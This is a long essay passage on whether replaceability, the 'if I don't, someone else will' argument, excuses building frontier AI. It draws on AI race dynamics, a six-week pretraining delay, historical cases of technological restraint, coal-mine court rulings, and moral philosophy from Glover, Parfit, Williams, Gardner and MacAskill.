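Merton's conditions hold for AI in 2026. The knowledge is widespread and the demand is enormous. Axios' *The race to catch Claude* (2026) reports that Anthropic raised $30 billion in February at a valuation of $380 billion. OpenAI was then about to release a model that resulted from a "code red", Altman's order in December to speed up development because of pressure from Google. Armed forces want the technology too. Also in February, the Pentagon threatened to end the government's use of Claude, Anthropic's model, in a dispute over its military uses.

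The developers are also very close in capability. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage from Amodei's November essay, in which he says that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. This is the best evidence that someone else would build it "about as soon". If one American company closed tomorrow, customers would probably have an equally capable model from another within months.

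But a company close behind the leader may owe some of its speed to the leader. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) reports that Anthropic accuses Chinese laboratories of copying Claude through "industrial-scale distillation", which means training a cheaper model on the outputs of a better one. Critics reply that distillation is a normal part of AI development. Either way, a company that distils a better model needs someone else to build that model first. For this reason, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, expect that slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones, which would have weaker models to distil and worse algorithms to steal. Amodei concedes that being ahead "accelerates the field".

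Besides its short lead in research, the United States has about nine times as much computing power for AI as China, according to Avi Parrack of the think tank Forethought in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (2026). A leading American laboratory has perhaps 3.5 times as much as its Chinese counterpart, which Parrack thinks would let it do research about 1.9 times as fast if their models were equally good. These figures are rough, and the advantage would shrink if American export controls on chips failed. But if they are roughly right and all the American companies slowed down, China would not develop AI as fast as those companies had.

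How soon someone else would build it therefore depends on who steps aside. If one engineer does, the delay $T' - T$ may be a few days or nothing. If one company does, the delay may be some months, or longer if its rivals have been copying it. If every company in the country that has most of the chips steps aside, it could be years.

### Technologies that people have held back

Human cloning is an older example of restraint than mirror bacteria. In 1996 scientists in Scotland produced Dolly the sheep, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell, and many people expected cloned babies within a few years. Chinese scientists cloned monkeys by a similar method in 2018, but nobody has produced credible evidence of a cloned child. Dozens of countries banned human cloning. The danger also held people back. Dolly was the only lamb to come from 277 reconstructed egg cells, and few doctors would want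 to expose women and babies to failure on that scale. Hardly anyone needed a clone either, because infertile couples had better options.

AI is dangerous, as cloning is, but there is more demand for it. A laboratory that trains the best model attracts customers, while one that cloned a child would have become notorious, and its staff might have gone to prison. The fact that people have held back from cloning is therefore good evidence that they do not build everything they can, but only weak evidence that they would hold back from something as profitable as AI.

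Heritable gene editing, which makes changes to an embryo's DNA that its descendants can inherit, has a stronger case because it might one day prevent serious diseases. Scientists at an international summit in 2015 agreed that it would be irresponsible to proceed until they had settled the safety questions and society broadly accepted the idea. In November 2018 He Jiankui, a Chinese biophysicist, announced that he had gone ahead anyway and edited the embryos of twin girls to try to make them resistant to HIV. A third gene-edited child was born the following year. Other scientists condemned him almost at once, and a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison.

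He Jiankui's case gives some support to the belief in inevitability, because it shows that one ambitious person can break a norm among scientists. But for years afterwards nobody else announced such a birth, so his breach did not start a race. Whether such a norm counts as a success depends on how much damage one breach does. Editing three children's genes was a serious wrong to them, but the world can absorb it. If one uncontrolled superintelligence could kill everybody, a norm that was broken even once would have failed. Training a frontier model does at least take far more money, staff and hardware than editing an embryo, so it would be harder for one person to do it in secret.

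The DNA pause of 1974 is closer to what AI developers now call pacing. Paul Berg, an American biochemist, and ten colleagues asked scientists to put off certain experiments, including ones that would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics. In February 1975, about 140 people met at Asilomar in California and replaced the pause with rules that required stricter containment for riskier experiments. By 1978, scientists in California had made human insulin in bacteria, so the pause did not prevent the technology or even delay it by much.

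The 1974 moratorium on some recombinant DNA experiments held because few laboratories could do the work, most of them relied on public funds, and the people who understood the danger were the same people who had to stop. Few laboratories can do frontier AI work either, and to some extent the people who understand its dangers are the ones who would have to stop. But frontier AI developers don't rely mostly on public funds. There was almost no biotechnology industry in 1974, whereas a frontier AI developer that stops for a year has to answer to investors and may lose customers to rivals.

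Nuclear weapons are a useful comparison because demand for them was strong. In 1963 President Kennedy worried that fifteen to twenty-five countries might have them within about a decade. More than sixty years later nine do, and South Africa built six bombs and then dismantled them. Many governments could have built a bomb but decided against it because allies promised to protect them, inspectors watched their reactors, and a treaty gave them some assurance that their neighbours wouldn't build one either. The need for enriched uranium or plutonium, which is hard to make and hide, also limited the spread of the weapons.

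Advanced AI chips play a similar role, since only a few firms can make them and large data centres are hard to hide. Lifland and colleagues think the US government could make American companies pace their work almost immediately, for example by requiring them to use all their computing power for serving customers. But a trained model is a file, so a thief can copy it, which is impossible with plutonium. Even for nuclear weapons, this kind of restraint slowed the technology and limited its spread but did not prevent it, and nine countries now have the bomb.

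### The German bomb

The atomic bomb is the most famous case of people building something because they thought an enemy would. In 1939, physicists who had fled Hitler warned that Germany might use the newly discovered process of fission to make a weapon, and Albert Einstein signed a letter to President Roosevelt about it. The fear was reasonable, since Hahn had discovered fission in Berlin, and Germany had excellent physicists and controlled uranium mines in occupied Czechoslovakia.

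But the Germans were not close. In 1942 their officials decided against an industrial effort to build a bomb, and the physicists continued a modest reactor project. That year the US Army took over the American work and began to expand it enormously. The Allies could not know about the German decision, so their mistake was excusable, but for most of the Manhattan Project the "someone else" who justified it was not building a bomb.

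Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, had joined the British side of the work because he thought only an Allied bomb could deter a German one. He later decided he had been wrong, since Hitler would probably not have been deterred. Early in 1944 he moved to Los Alamos. There, as he recalled in his 1985 essay *Leaving the Bomb Project*, he heard General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, say at dinner that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. Towards the end of the year it became clear that the Germans had given up on building a bomb. Rotblat concluded that he had no reason to stay, asked to leave, and sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve.

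Almost everyone else stayed. Germany surrendered in May 1945, and the scientists tested the first bomb in July. When Rotblat asked colleagues why they were carrying on, they most often said they were curious whether their calculations were right. Others hoped the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and some feared for their careers. None of these was the reason the project had started, and only saving lives is a serious argument for finishing a weapon. By then the project employed well over a hundred thousand people and had cost nearly two billion dollars. A programme that size doesn't stop just because the original reason for it is gone, especially if nobody wrote down at the start what would count as a reason to stop.

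Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to think that nobody could build AI safely. A similar condition about rivals would specify how far behind they must be, or what sort of agreement they must sign, before the company slows down.

Physicists would surely have built a nuclear weapon eventually, even if Germany wasn't building one. But the Soviet test in August 1949, only four years after the first American one, doesn't show how soon another country would have succeeded without an American bomb to copy. Soviet spies had passed on detailed plans from Los Alamos, and the first Soviet bomb closely followed the design of the one dropped on Nagasaki. Soviet leaders had also made the work an urgent priority only after Hiroshima, when they saw what was possible.

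### The other coal mine

Courts have judged the same kind of claim about coal. In 2019 Gloucester Resources asked a court in New South Wales to approve an open-cut mine near the town of Gloucester. The company argued that if the court refused, steelmakers would buy their coal from another mine, perhaps in India or Indonesia, and the effect on the climate would be the same.

Brian Preston, the chief judge of the state's Land and Environment Court, rejected this argument on two grounds. The company had not shown that the other mines would replace its coal. He also held that the possibility of another project doing the same harm was no reason to approve one that certainly would. He refused the mine, partly for its effect on the climate and partly because it would spoil the valley and harm the local community. His second ground is as much moral as factual, and it concerns whether people are excused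 for doing harm that someone else would otherwise do.

The English case was about a mine near Whitehaven, in Cumbria. The company said that British coal would replace American coal in European steelworks, so total emissions would not rise. The minister gave permission in 2022, accepting that the mine would be roughly neutral for the climate. In September 2024 a High Court judge, David Holgate, quashed the permission. The Supreme Court had ruled three months earlier that planners must assess the emissions from burning a fuel as well as those from extracting it, and Holgate found the assumption that the mine would cause no net increase legally flawed. He was judging whether the minister's decision was lawful, so he did not have to settle how much coal American mines would leave in the ground.

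Economics explains why perfect replacement is unlikely. When a mine closes, the price of coal goes up a little. Other mines respond by digging more, but some buyers respond by using less. Let $\varepsilon_s$ be the percentage by which other producers raise their output when the price rises by 1 percent, and $\varepsilon_d$ the percentage by which buyers cut their use. For a mine that is small compared with the market, the share of its coal that nobody replaces is

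$$\frac{\varepsilon_d}{\varepsilon_s + \varepsilon_d}.$$

If $\varepsilon_s$ is 1 and $\varepsilon_d$ is 0.5, a third of the coal stays unburned. Replacement is complete only if buyers don't react to the price at all, or if other mines can expand without limit at no extra cost. A US federal appeals court made much the same point in 2017, when it called the Bureau of Land Management's assumption of perfect replacement for some coal leases in Wyoming irrational.

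Chips, researchers and customers are like coal in that if one AI company gives them up, its rivals can take them, perhaps at slightly better prices. But other developers can also learn a good deal from a company's frontier model, through its outputs, through published methods, or simply from the proof that something works, whereas mines don't learn how to dig from another mine's coal. So when a leading AI company holds back, its rivals gain resources but have less to learn from, and the net effect could be to speed them up or slow them down. The courts' approach still makes sense. Anyone who says that a replacement would appear should have to say who would provide it, how soon, and how much of it.

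### What a six-week delay changes

Anthropic's delay of its next model is a small real-life test of whether someone else would build it. On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that the company had put off the model's pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of text, by at least six weeks, from November to January. The main purpose was to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that he also said it might last longer if progress was unsatisfactory. He called six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race.

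The next day, Lifland (2026) wrote in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that the AI Futures Project's median estimate was that dangerous capabilities would be delayed by two to three days. He and his colleagues suspect that this is slightly too low. It is less than the "week or two" by which Hinton thinks his own absence would have delayed the field.

The figure is so small mainly because Anthropic did not stop its research. Its staff could go on running experiments and improving their methods, so the run that starts in January can use whatever they learn in the meantime. The company mostly loses some weeks of help from a stronger model. We can therefore learn little from the estimate about whether a rival would take Anthropic's place, since Anthropic's own research made up for most of the loss.

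Other measures have larger effects in the same family of forecasts. Amodei has proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger new model for AI research, and Anthropic is trying a 14-day version. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the group's latest forecasting model to estimate how much both versions would delay artificial superintelligence (ASI). They say the effect is limited because researchers can keep using the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies limit the share of their computing power that goes into making models more capable.

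| Measure | Estimated delay | What it delays |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic puts off one pretraining run by six weeks | 2 to 3 days | Dangerous capabilities (Lifland) |
| 14-day wait before using each new model for AI research | About 2 weeks | Full automation of AI research (Lifland) |
| The same 14-day wait | 37 days | Superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
| 60-day wait | 126 days | Superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
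| Cap of 15 percent on computing power for capabilities research, from January 2027 | About a year | The intelligence explosion, when AI rapidly improves itself (Larsen and Dean) |

The rows have different end points, so they are only roughly comparable. They still differ by a factor of more than a hundred, depending on what people slow down and for how long. Anyone who thinks AI will come just as soon whatever people do would have to reject most of the table.

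There are good reasons to treat all these numbers with caution. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) describes the group's forecasting model, which the group has since revised. The model extends the trend in the length of coding tasks that AI systems can complete, measured by how long the tasks take people. It then estimates how much AI will speed up AI research, first by writing the code and later by choosing which experiments to run. In most of its simulations, better software accounts for most of the progress, which helps explain why delaying one large training run has so little effect.

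Only some of the model's settings are based on data, and its makers call the others "intuitive guesses". It does not separately model shortages of training data or the use of AI to design and build better hardware. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), a note from a group that tests AI systems, counts 33 parameters in the model and criticises it for being extremely sensitive to the task-length measure. The model's makers acknowledge this, and one of them adjusts his own forecasts away from its output because he assumes it contains mistakes he hasn't found.

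A more important gap here is that none of the inputs described in 2025, such as computing power, labour and skill at choosing experiments, represents a competitor's decision to copy a delay or take advantage of it. Yet Amodei's strategy, which he calls a "Race to the Top", depends on rivals copying Anthropic. He says that when job candidates tell other companies they chose Anthropic for some responsible practice, those companies quickly become more interested in that practice. If OpenAI and Google each put off a training run because Anthropic had, the total effect of the delay could be several times larger, but if they used the six weeks to win Anthropic's customers, it could be zero or worse.

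There is little evidence so far on whether AI companies imitate each other's pauses. Nolan (2026) reported that OpenAI paused some training for two weeks in August 2026, and that by early September Anthropic had disclosed a pause of several weeks. But each company had just had its own incidents to deal with, so it isn't clear that either was following the other. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that OpenAI echoed the call for guardrails after the November announcement, though echoing a call is easier than delaying a model.

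Part of a delay's effect can also be lost later, because a company's researchers may accumulate unused improvements while it holds back from training. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) warn in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* that these improvements can leak to others or let the company catch up quickly once it resumes. According to AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang*, a limit on training leads to a later rush only if people lift or evade it suddenly and can then get most of the way back to where they would have been. A six-week delay during which research continues fits that description well, but a slow, agreed relaxation would not.

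The number of days is also a poor measure of what Anthropic was trying to do. If the company uses the time to make its model harder to steal, it may slow down whoever would have stolen it. If it uses the time to align the model better, the model arrives almost as soon but behaves differently.

### How belief in inevitability can make itself true

Merton, who studied multiple discoveries, also coined the phrase "self-fulfilling prophecy". His 1948 example was a bank with plenty of assets that fails because customers hear a rumour that it is about to fail and rush to withdraw their money. A customer who joins the rush late is right to worry, but only because so many others have already withdrawn their money.

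Beliefs about AI can work the same way. A company that expects a rival to build a system regardless has less reason to wait, so it hurries, and the rival sees this and hurries too. Investors who think the technology is certain to come put money into it, which pays for the chips that make it come sooner. Officials who think nobody can regulate it don't spend years learning how, so they have no means of doing it when someone asks whether regulation is possible.

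The recent history of the industry fits this pattern. Altman, who thought AI unstoppable and wanted someone other than Google to get there first, helped to found OpenAI in 2015. OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022, and Google's managers declared a "code red". Three years later, Google had caught up enough that Altman declared a code red at OpenAI. Former OpenAI staff had started Anthropic in 2021, partly because they wanted a more careful company at the frontier, and it too became a rival for the others to chase. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, criticises the Race to the Top on these grounds, arguing that by racing towards superintelligence to set a good example, Anthropic gets others to race towards it too.

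The belief may still have been true to begin with. Google was working on AI before OpenAI existed, and people would have wanted good chatbots whatever anyone predicted. A forecast can come true partly on its own and partly because people acted on it, and it is very hard to measure the two parts separately. But someone who helps bring AI about sooner can't then treat the early date as if they had no part in it. The bank's customers could at least say they heard the rumour from someone else, whereas the heads of frontier developers are often the ones spreading it. Investors, governments and rivals also believe them more readily than they would believe anyone else.

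## Whether being replaceable makes it permissible

Even if an equally skilled and quick replacement is waiting, it is unclear what follows morally. In July 2002 British prime minister Tony Blair said that the country could close its arms industry if it wanted to, but that the result would be that "someone else supplies the arms that we supply". Butterflies and Wheels' *If I don’t do it somebody else will* quotes him and answers with a story about three young men who come across an old man alone. One is set on robbing the old man, and his friends can't dissuade him. If one of the friends then commits the robbery instead, it would be absurd to call that friend blameless.

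It is harder to say where the friend's defence goes wrong. Written out in full, it runs:

1. If I don't do this, someone else will do it just as soon and with the same results.
2. So nobody will be worse off if I do it than if I don't.
3. An act is wrong only if it leaves somebody worse off than they would otherwise have been.
4. So it is not wrong for me to do it.

Consequentialists judge an act by comparing it with its alternatives, which is why they let surgeons amputate gangrenous legs. Butterflies and Wheels overlooks this when it objects that, for consequentialists, an act with a bad consequence is wrong whatever anyone else would have done. A critic of the "someone else will do it" argument needs to show either that refusing would change something or that an act can be wrong even when it leaves nobody worse off.

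### Glover's scientist and the bean bandits

The British philosopher Jonathan Glover wrote the classic paper on this argument, "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It", in 1975 (Polish translation, Glover, 2003). His main example is a scientist who takes a job developing chemical and biological weapons. The scientist admits that it would be better if his country did no such research, but he says, correctly, that someone else will do it if he doesn't. Glover points out that a hired killer or a police torturer could use the same defence, since there is always somebody willing to do those jobs. But he can't simply dismiss the defence, because he thinks people should decide what to do by the consequences.

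Some people who say "it makes no difference" mean that the difference is too small to matter. Often the size of the problem has misled them. Someone who saves one person from a famine has done a great deal for that person, even though the famine goes on. In other cases the effect on each person really is tiny. If I leave my heater on during a power shortage, I may prolong the blackout for everybody by a hundredth of a second, which is too short for anyone to notice.

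Glover uses the term "discrimination threshold" for the point at which people begin to notice an effect. At an absolute threshold, the outcome changes all at once, as in an election where one candidate has 1,000 votes and a rival loses with 999 but wins with 1,001. A vote that doesn't change who wins has no effect on the result, whereas the heater does a little harm each time. For cases like the heater, he proposes a principle of divisibility: if a hundred acts like mine together do a noticeable harm, I have done a hundredth of it.

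To defend the principle, he imagines a village where a hundred unarmed people are eating lunch, each with a plate of a hundred baked beans. A hundred armed bandits arrive, and each takes one villager's plate. Before the next raid the bandits develop scruples, so they tie the villagers up and each bandit takes a single bean from every plate. Nobody can notice the loss of one bean. The bandits leave "pleased to have done no harm" (quoted in Futility Closet's *Bean Counting*, 2013).

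In both raids the villagers lose all 10,000 beans, and each bandit eats a hundred. If a harm that nobody can notice counts as zero, then the second raid did no harm at all, because a hundred times a hundred zeros is still zero. On the principle of divisibility, each bandit's share is the same as it was the week before:

$$\frac{100\ \text{lunches}}{100\ \text{bandits}} = 1\ \text{lunch each}.$$

Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2019) records a good objection from a student in an ethics class. Everyone in Los Angeles adds to the smog, but each person adds so little that having a share in the harm may not be enough to show that anyone has done wrong. The bandits' shares are large only because there are as many bandits as villagers. If 10,000 bandits had taken one bean each, each would have been responsible for a hundredth of a lunch. Glover has shown that small harms are real and add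 up, but people still have to compare their share with what they would have to give up to avoid it.

The principle does not help at all against full replacement. If a 101st bandit, as hungry as the rest, is waiting outside the village to take the place of anyone who stays at home, then staying at home saves the villagers nothing. The weapons scientist is in the same position. His contribution may be large, even brilliant, but the weapons will be just as deadly without him if his replacement is as good.

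Derek Parfit, another British philosopher, showed in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that counting shares can give the wrong answer when a replacement is available. He imagines a hundred miners in a flooding shaft, and four rescuers who can raise the lift by standing on a platform. You could join them, or you could go elsewhere and save ten other people by yourself. If you join them, your share is a hundred lives divided by five, or twenty, which is more than ten. But the miners would have lived without your help, and the ten would die, so clearly you should save the ten. Replaceability therefore matters when people choose between good acts, and anyone who thinks it irrelevant to bad ones has to explain the difference.

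### What a refusal can change

Glover answers the scientist mainly by looking for effects outside the weapons laboratory. A scientist who refuses the job can look for more useful work, which the other applicants may not care about doing. If his colleagues respect him, his taking the job would make weapons research slightly more respectable. Refusing on principle would make it slightly less respectable, whereas applicants who lost the job to him would only grumble about the shortage of posts. Refusing also lets him campaign against the research without looking like a hypocrite.

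The job may change him too. Suppose he takes it planning to work as slowly as he can without being fired. He has to deceive his colleagues every day, and he may find it hard to keep the habit out of the rest of his life.

Some of these effects reinforce themselves, and Glover calls them spirals. When people stop buying a currency, others lose confidence in it and stop buying too. A small party that wins more votes looks less hopeless, so it wins more votes next time. Similarly, one scientist's refusal may make it slightly easier for the next one to refuse, until replacements become hard to find. Nobody can predict when a spiral will begin or how fast it will go. But spirals, unlike the principle of divisibility, are relevant even when someone else would fully replace the person who refuses, because a person who is easy to replace today may, by refusing, help make the next person harder to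 replace.

Glover admits that such effects do not always settle the matter. The scientist in his example might be obscure, with a large family and no other prospects, so that refusing the job would impress nobody and leave his children poorer. A consequentialist may then have to conclude that it is permissible for him to take it.

People often reply, "What if everyone did that?" Glover, drawing on the philosopher David Lyons, thinks this doesn't help because a fair test has to include all the facts that matter. If every scientist took a weapons job whenever an equally good scientist would otherwise take it, there would be no more weapons than before. Leaving out what other people will do makes the test dangerous. A country might disarm because it would be best if every country did, and then find that its enemies had kept their weapons.

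### George and his integrity

Bernard Williams, a critic of consequentialism, denied that an act is wrong only if it leaves somebody worse off. In a 1973 essay, he describes George, a chemist who badly needs work and is offered a job making chemical weapons, which he opposes. As MacAskill (2013) recounts in *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference*, George learns that if he refuses, someone else will do the job with far greater zeal. Williams thinks George still has a strong reason to refuse. If so, George's reason is at least as strong when his replacement would be no worse than he is.

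The reason is integrity, which here means acting in line with one's deepest commitments. Williams thought our moral relation to the world is partly a sense of what we can and cannot live with. If George has to treat his horror of chemical weapons as just an unpleasant feeling, and ignore it whenever his salary outweighs it, he loses part of himself.

Glover is unconvinced. He says people are sometimes right to ignore their moral feelings, and gives the example of an atheist with a religious upbringing who still feels guilty about staying in bed on Sunday. He also suspects that a concern for clean hands is selfish, and illustrates this with a story from *The Brothers Karamazov*. A wicked old woman is in a lake of fire, and her guardian angel tries to pull her out with an onion she once gave a beggar. When other sinners catch hold of her, she kicks them away, shouting that it is her onion,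 but it breaks and she falls back in.

The story works well against another of Williams's characters, Jim, who can save nineteen prisoners by shooting a twentieth whom soldiers would otherwise kill along with the rest. If Jim refuses in order to protect his integrity, nineteen people die whom he could have saved. (Williams himself thought that Jim should probably shoot.) But the story doesn't work against George if his replacement would do exactly what he would have done, because his refusal then leaves nobody outside his family worse off. Refusing the job is as harmless as taking it seemed to be, on the same assumption. The no-difference argument therefore shows at most that George may take the job, and it gives him no reason to.

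But integrity can't fully explain what is wrong with making such weapons. It gives George a reason to refuse only because he already objects to them. A chemist who has never thought about the victims can take the job without losing any integrity, and few people would think better of him for that.

### Harms that several people ensure

Parfit gives a clearer case against the no-difference argument. Two people, X and Y, shoot a man at the same moment, and either shot alone would have killed him. X's shot leaves the man no worse off, since Y's would have killed him anyway, and the same is true of Y's shot. If an act is wrong only when it leaves somebody worse off, neither of them did anything wrong, which is absurd.

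In *Reasons and Persons* Parfit accepts that neither X nor Y harmed the man, in the sense of leaving him worse off than he would have been. But he says an act can be wrong without doing harm in this sense, if it is one of a set of acts that together harm someone. To avoid including everybody, he counts only the smallest group whose members could have prevented the harm by all acting differently. That group includes X and Y but not the dancer Fred Astaire, even though the man would also have lived if all three had acted differently.

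This answer fits the weapons scientist less well, because X and Y both fired, whereas the scientist's replacement has only applied for the job. Suppose a laboratory needs fifty chemists and sixty are willing. To stop the work, eleven of the sixty would have to refuse, leaving only forty-nine. Any eleven would do, so there is no single smallest group. Parfit noticed the same difficulty in a case where five people stand on the miners' platform and four would have been enough. Most of us would say that only the fifty chemists who got the jobs made the weapons, even though all sixty were equally willing. But that judgement is about who did the work, and we can't reach it by asking whose refusal would have prevented the work.

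Four years later Parfit withdrew his solution. In *What We Together Do* (Parfit, 1988), a rough draft he never published, he writes that "the mistake was mine" and holds that X and Y act wrongly together but not individually. He is using "wrongly" in what he calls the objective sense, which concerns what people ought to do if they know all the relevant facts.

Parfit treats blame as a separate question, which he thinks depends on what people intended and had reason to believe. If each man meant to kill and didn't know about the other, both attempted murder, and it would be fair to punish both as murderers. If they agreed beforehand to shoot, each did wrong in agreeing, because this made the other more likely to fire.

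He also thinks that people who expect their refusal to be useless should often refuse anyway. He compares them to walkers in a flat valley who can reach higher ground only together. If refusing requires no sacrifice, it can't make things worse, and it will make them better if enough others refuse too, so even a slight chance that they will is a sufficient reason. Refusing a job usually requires some sacrifice, so the chance must be large enough, or the harm great enough, to justify it. But Parfit had already argued in the book that "when the stakes are very high, no chance, however small, should be ignored". His example was a nuclear engineer who faces a one-in-a-million chance of killing a million people.

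### Contributing without making a difference

The judgement about the fifty chemists depends on a distinction between contributing to something and making a difference to whether it happens. A bus driver who takes forty people to work contributes to their getting there, even if a standby driver at the depot would otherwise have taken them.

The Oxford legal philosopher John Gardner used this distinction to explain complicity, which is responsibility for helping someone else do wrong. He argued in *Complicity and Causality* (2007) that a person is complicit in a wrong only if they contribute causally to it. Suppose I lend a crowbar to a burglar who could easily have got in without it. If he uses it to open the window, I have contributed to the burglary, even though it would have happened anyway. If he leaves it in his van, I have only tried to help, which may be wrong but does not make me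 complicit.

Gardner then considers an arms dealer who says that somebody else would make the same sales. Gardner thinks the dealer still makes a difference, because he adds his own sales and prevents the ones his competitors would have made. The two numbers may be equal, but he can't just cancel one against the other, because he has to answer for his own sales in a way that he doesn't have to answer for theirs. He could try to justify his sales by pointing to the ones he prevented, but only if he made his in order to prevent theirs. Most arms dealers sell for the money, so they can't use this defence.

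Glover would probably say that this confuses judging an act with judging a person, since the same guns reach the same soldiers whatever the dealer was thinking. But a person who offers a justification claims to have acted for a good enough reason, and it is fair to ask whether that was really their reason. If a man pushes a stranger over out of spite, and a falling tile misses the stranger's head as a result, the push was lucky, but the man can't say he did it to save the stranger.

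Gardner thinks that, other things being equal, people should care as much about preventing other people's wrongs as about avoiding their own. His view could therefore permit someone to join a harmful trade if doing so keeps out a worse competitor, provided that this is their reason for joining.

### The case for counting replaceability

William MacAskill, a philosopher who helped found the effective altruism movement, thinks people who want to do good should pay much more attention to who would replace them. He imagines Sophie, a graduate who could work for a medical charity in a poor country. If she would save ten lives a week there and the next-best applicant would save nine, her taking the job saves one extra life a week. She could instead take a job that pays three times as much and donate two-thirds of her salary. Someone else would have done that job too, but they would probably have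 kept nearly all the money, so almost everything she donates is extra.

MacAskill then applies the same reasoning to harmful work. Suppose the best-paid job open to Sophie is as an engineer at a petrochemical company, whose emissions speed up climate change. If she refuses, another engineer will take the job and the company will emit just as much, so her accepting it makes nobody suffer more from climate change, and some people benefit from her donations. He argues that the world's poorest people, if asked, would all want her to take the job. This is a strong argument, because people who object to harmful work usually claim to object on behalf of its victims.

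MacAskill gives the real example of Oskar Schindler, who ran munitions factories for the Nazis, deliberately kept them inefficient, and used the profits to save about 1,200 Jews. Almost everyone admires Schindler for this. MacAskill also mentions Friedrich Engels, who hated working for a capitalist firm but did it so that he could support Karl Marx.

He does not defend working as a hit man or a concentration camp guard. He is also more cautious about speculating in wheat, because a different trader would make different trades and harm different people, so some of Sophie's victims would be worse off because of her. In that case, the good she does with the money must be much greater than the harm.

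Replaceability justifies less in these examples than it may seem to. Schindler's defence is that he saved 1,200 people. If he hadn't, he would be a man who made munitions for the Nazis because somebody else would have made them anyway, and nobody would admire that. Being replaceable reduces the harm that counts against an act, but the act must still do some good to be justified.

### Why replacement is rarely complete

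The people who popularised replaceability came to think that they had oversold it. MacAskill and Benjamin Todd founded 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation that in its early days sometimes suggested that the direct effect of taking a job was close to zero. In 80,000 Hours' *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015), Todd apologised for having been misleadingly simple. An employer that loses its first choice may find no suitable second choice at the same salary and leave the job empty. If it does hire someone else, that person will often be noticeably worse at the work. Todd adds that someone who does a lot of harm in a job still does a lot even if replacement halves it.

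The replacement also has to come from somewhere. In his master's thesis, *Which ethical careers make a difference?* (Todd, 2012), Todd criticised the simple method of comparing a worker only with whoever would have had the job instead. That person leaves another job open, someone else fills it, and so on down a chain. Suppose that if Lena accepts a post at a laboratory, Tom will work at a university and Ruth at an insurance company. If Lena declines, Tom gets the laboratory post, Ruth goes to the university and Lena ends up in insurance. Writing $L$, $T$ and $R$ for the good that each of them would do in a given place, the effect of Lena's accepting is

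$$(L_{\text{lab}} - T_{\text{lab}}) + (T_{\text{univ}} - R_{\text{univ}}) + (R_{\text{ins}} - L_{\text{ins}}).$$

The simple method counts only the first bracket. If Lena and Tom would do identical work at the laboratory, that bracket is zero, but the others may not be. So the first premise of the no-difference argument can be true of a particular job even if taking it leaves some people worse off. Todd still concluded in the thesis that such effects usually decide which job an ethically minded person should choose, and he thought people should count them properly.

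In *Replaceability arguments are overblown*, the software engineer Ben Kuhn adds that some firms have no fixed number of jobs. He says the trading company Jane Street hires everyone it can find who is good enough, so a qualified person who chooses not to work there leaves it one person smaller. For firms that compete over a limited supply of workers, he applies the same economics as for coal mines and concludes that if one worker withdraws, others make up only part of the loss.

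In a comment on the essay, Todd estimated that each extra person who wants a certain kind of job typically creates between 0.2 and 0.8 of a job. Another commenter, Paul, doubted that firms that hire everyone good enough differ from other firms as much as Kuhn supposes. As more people enter the field, each is worth less to employers, so firms gradually raise the standard and turn away people they would once have hired. This correction is reasonable, but replacement is still far from complete.

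### One researcher's decision

Suppose a frontier developer offers Lena a job making its models more capable. She thinks there is some chance the models will eventually kill everyone, and she is sure the company has other good candidates.

MacAskill's argument fits her case better than the wheat trader's. The risk of extinction falls on everyone, as climate change does, so her taking the job would not shift the danger from one group to another. If Tom would do the same work just as fast but spend his salary on himself, while she would give half of hers to AI safety research, then people in general have reason to prefer that she take the job.

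But she should ask where Tom will go if she takes the job. If he joins a rival developer, the field has gained a researcher, and she has added to the danger even though he would have done her job just as well. The same is true if the company hires everyone who is good enough, because it will then employ them both.

A made-up figure shows how much this matters. Say that her work would raise the chance of everyone's dying by one in a hundred million if nobody replaced any of it. With eight billion people, that comes to 80 expected deaths. On Todd's range of 0.2 to 0.8, the harm she adds is

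$$80 \times 0.2 = 16 \quad\text{to}\quad 80 \times 0.8 = 64$$

expected deaths. Nobody knows the true figure, and Häggström's warning about multiplying tiny probabilities by enormous losses applies here too. Still, replacement would have to be almost perfect to make a harm of this size negligible.

Lena may answer that her work could also help cure diseases. But if someone else would otherwise do the work, they would help cure them too. She can't claim full credit for the benefits and then say that the risks would have existed without her. She can count in full only what her replacement would not have done, such as her donations, or the research she would do elsewhere if she refused.

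She can also test her own motives, as Gardner's view requires, by asking whether she would turn the job down if she learned that it would stay empty without her. If she would still take it, because the problems are fascinating or the pay is good, the other candidates are not her reason for accepting, and she shouldn't offer them as her justification.

Her replaceability may still affect how much blame she deserves. If she has good reason to think she will add very little risk, she is less to blame than a colleague who knows that the project depends on him. But she needs to have checked, and her excuse is weaker if she preferred not to know. 80,000 Hours suggests asking an employer what it would do if it couldn't hire you, which takes one conversation.

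None of this helps the company's managers defend the project. Each of a thousand researchers may be easy to replace, but that is no reason to think that all of them together should be building the system. The managers can say that another company would build it instead, but that company's managers can say the same about them. If the system turns out to be a disaster, the two companies will be in the same position as X and Y, who each point out that the other also fired.

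## The claim that a careful developer is better than a careless one

The managers can still say that the other company would do it worse. This is a bolder defence, because they are now claiming that building the system does some good. A lorry driver might say the same about delivering explosives if the only other driver at the depot drinks. Whether he is right depends on how much the other driver drinks, and on there being only one load, since a second load would put the other driver on the road anyway.

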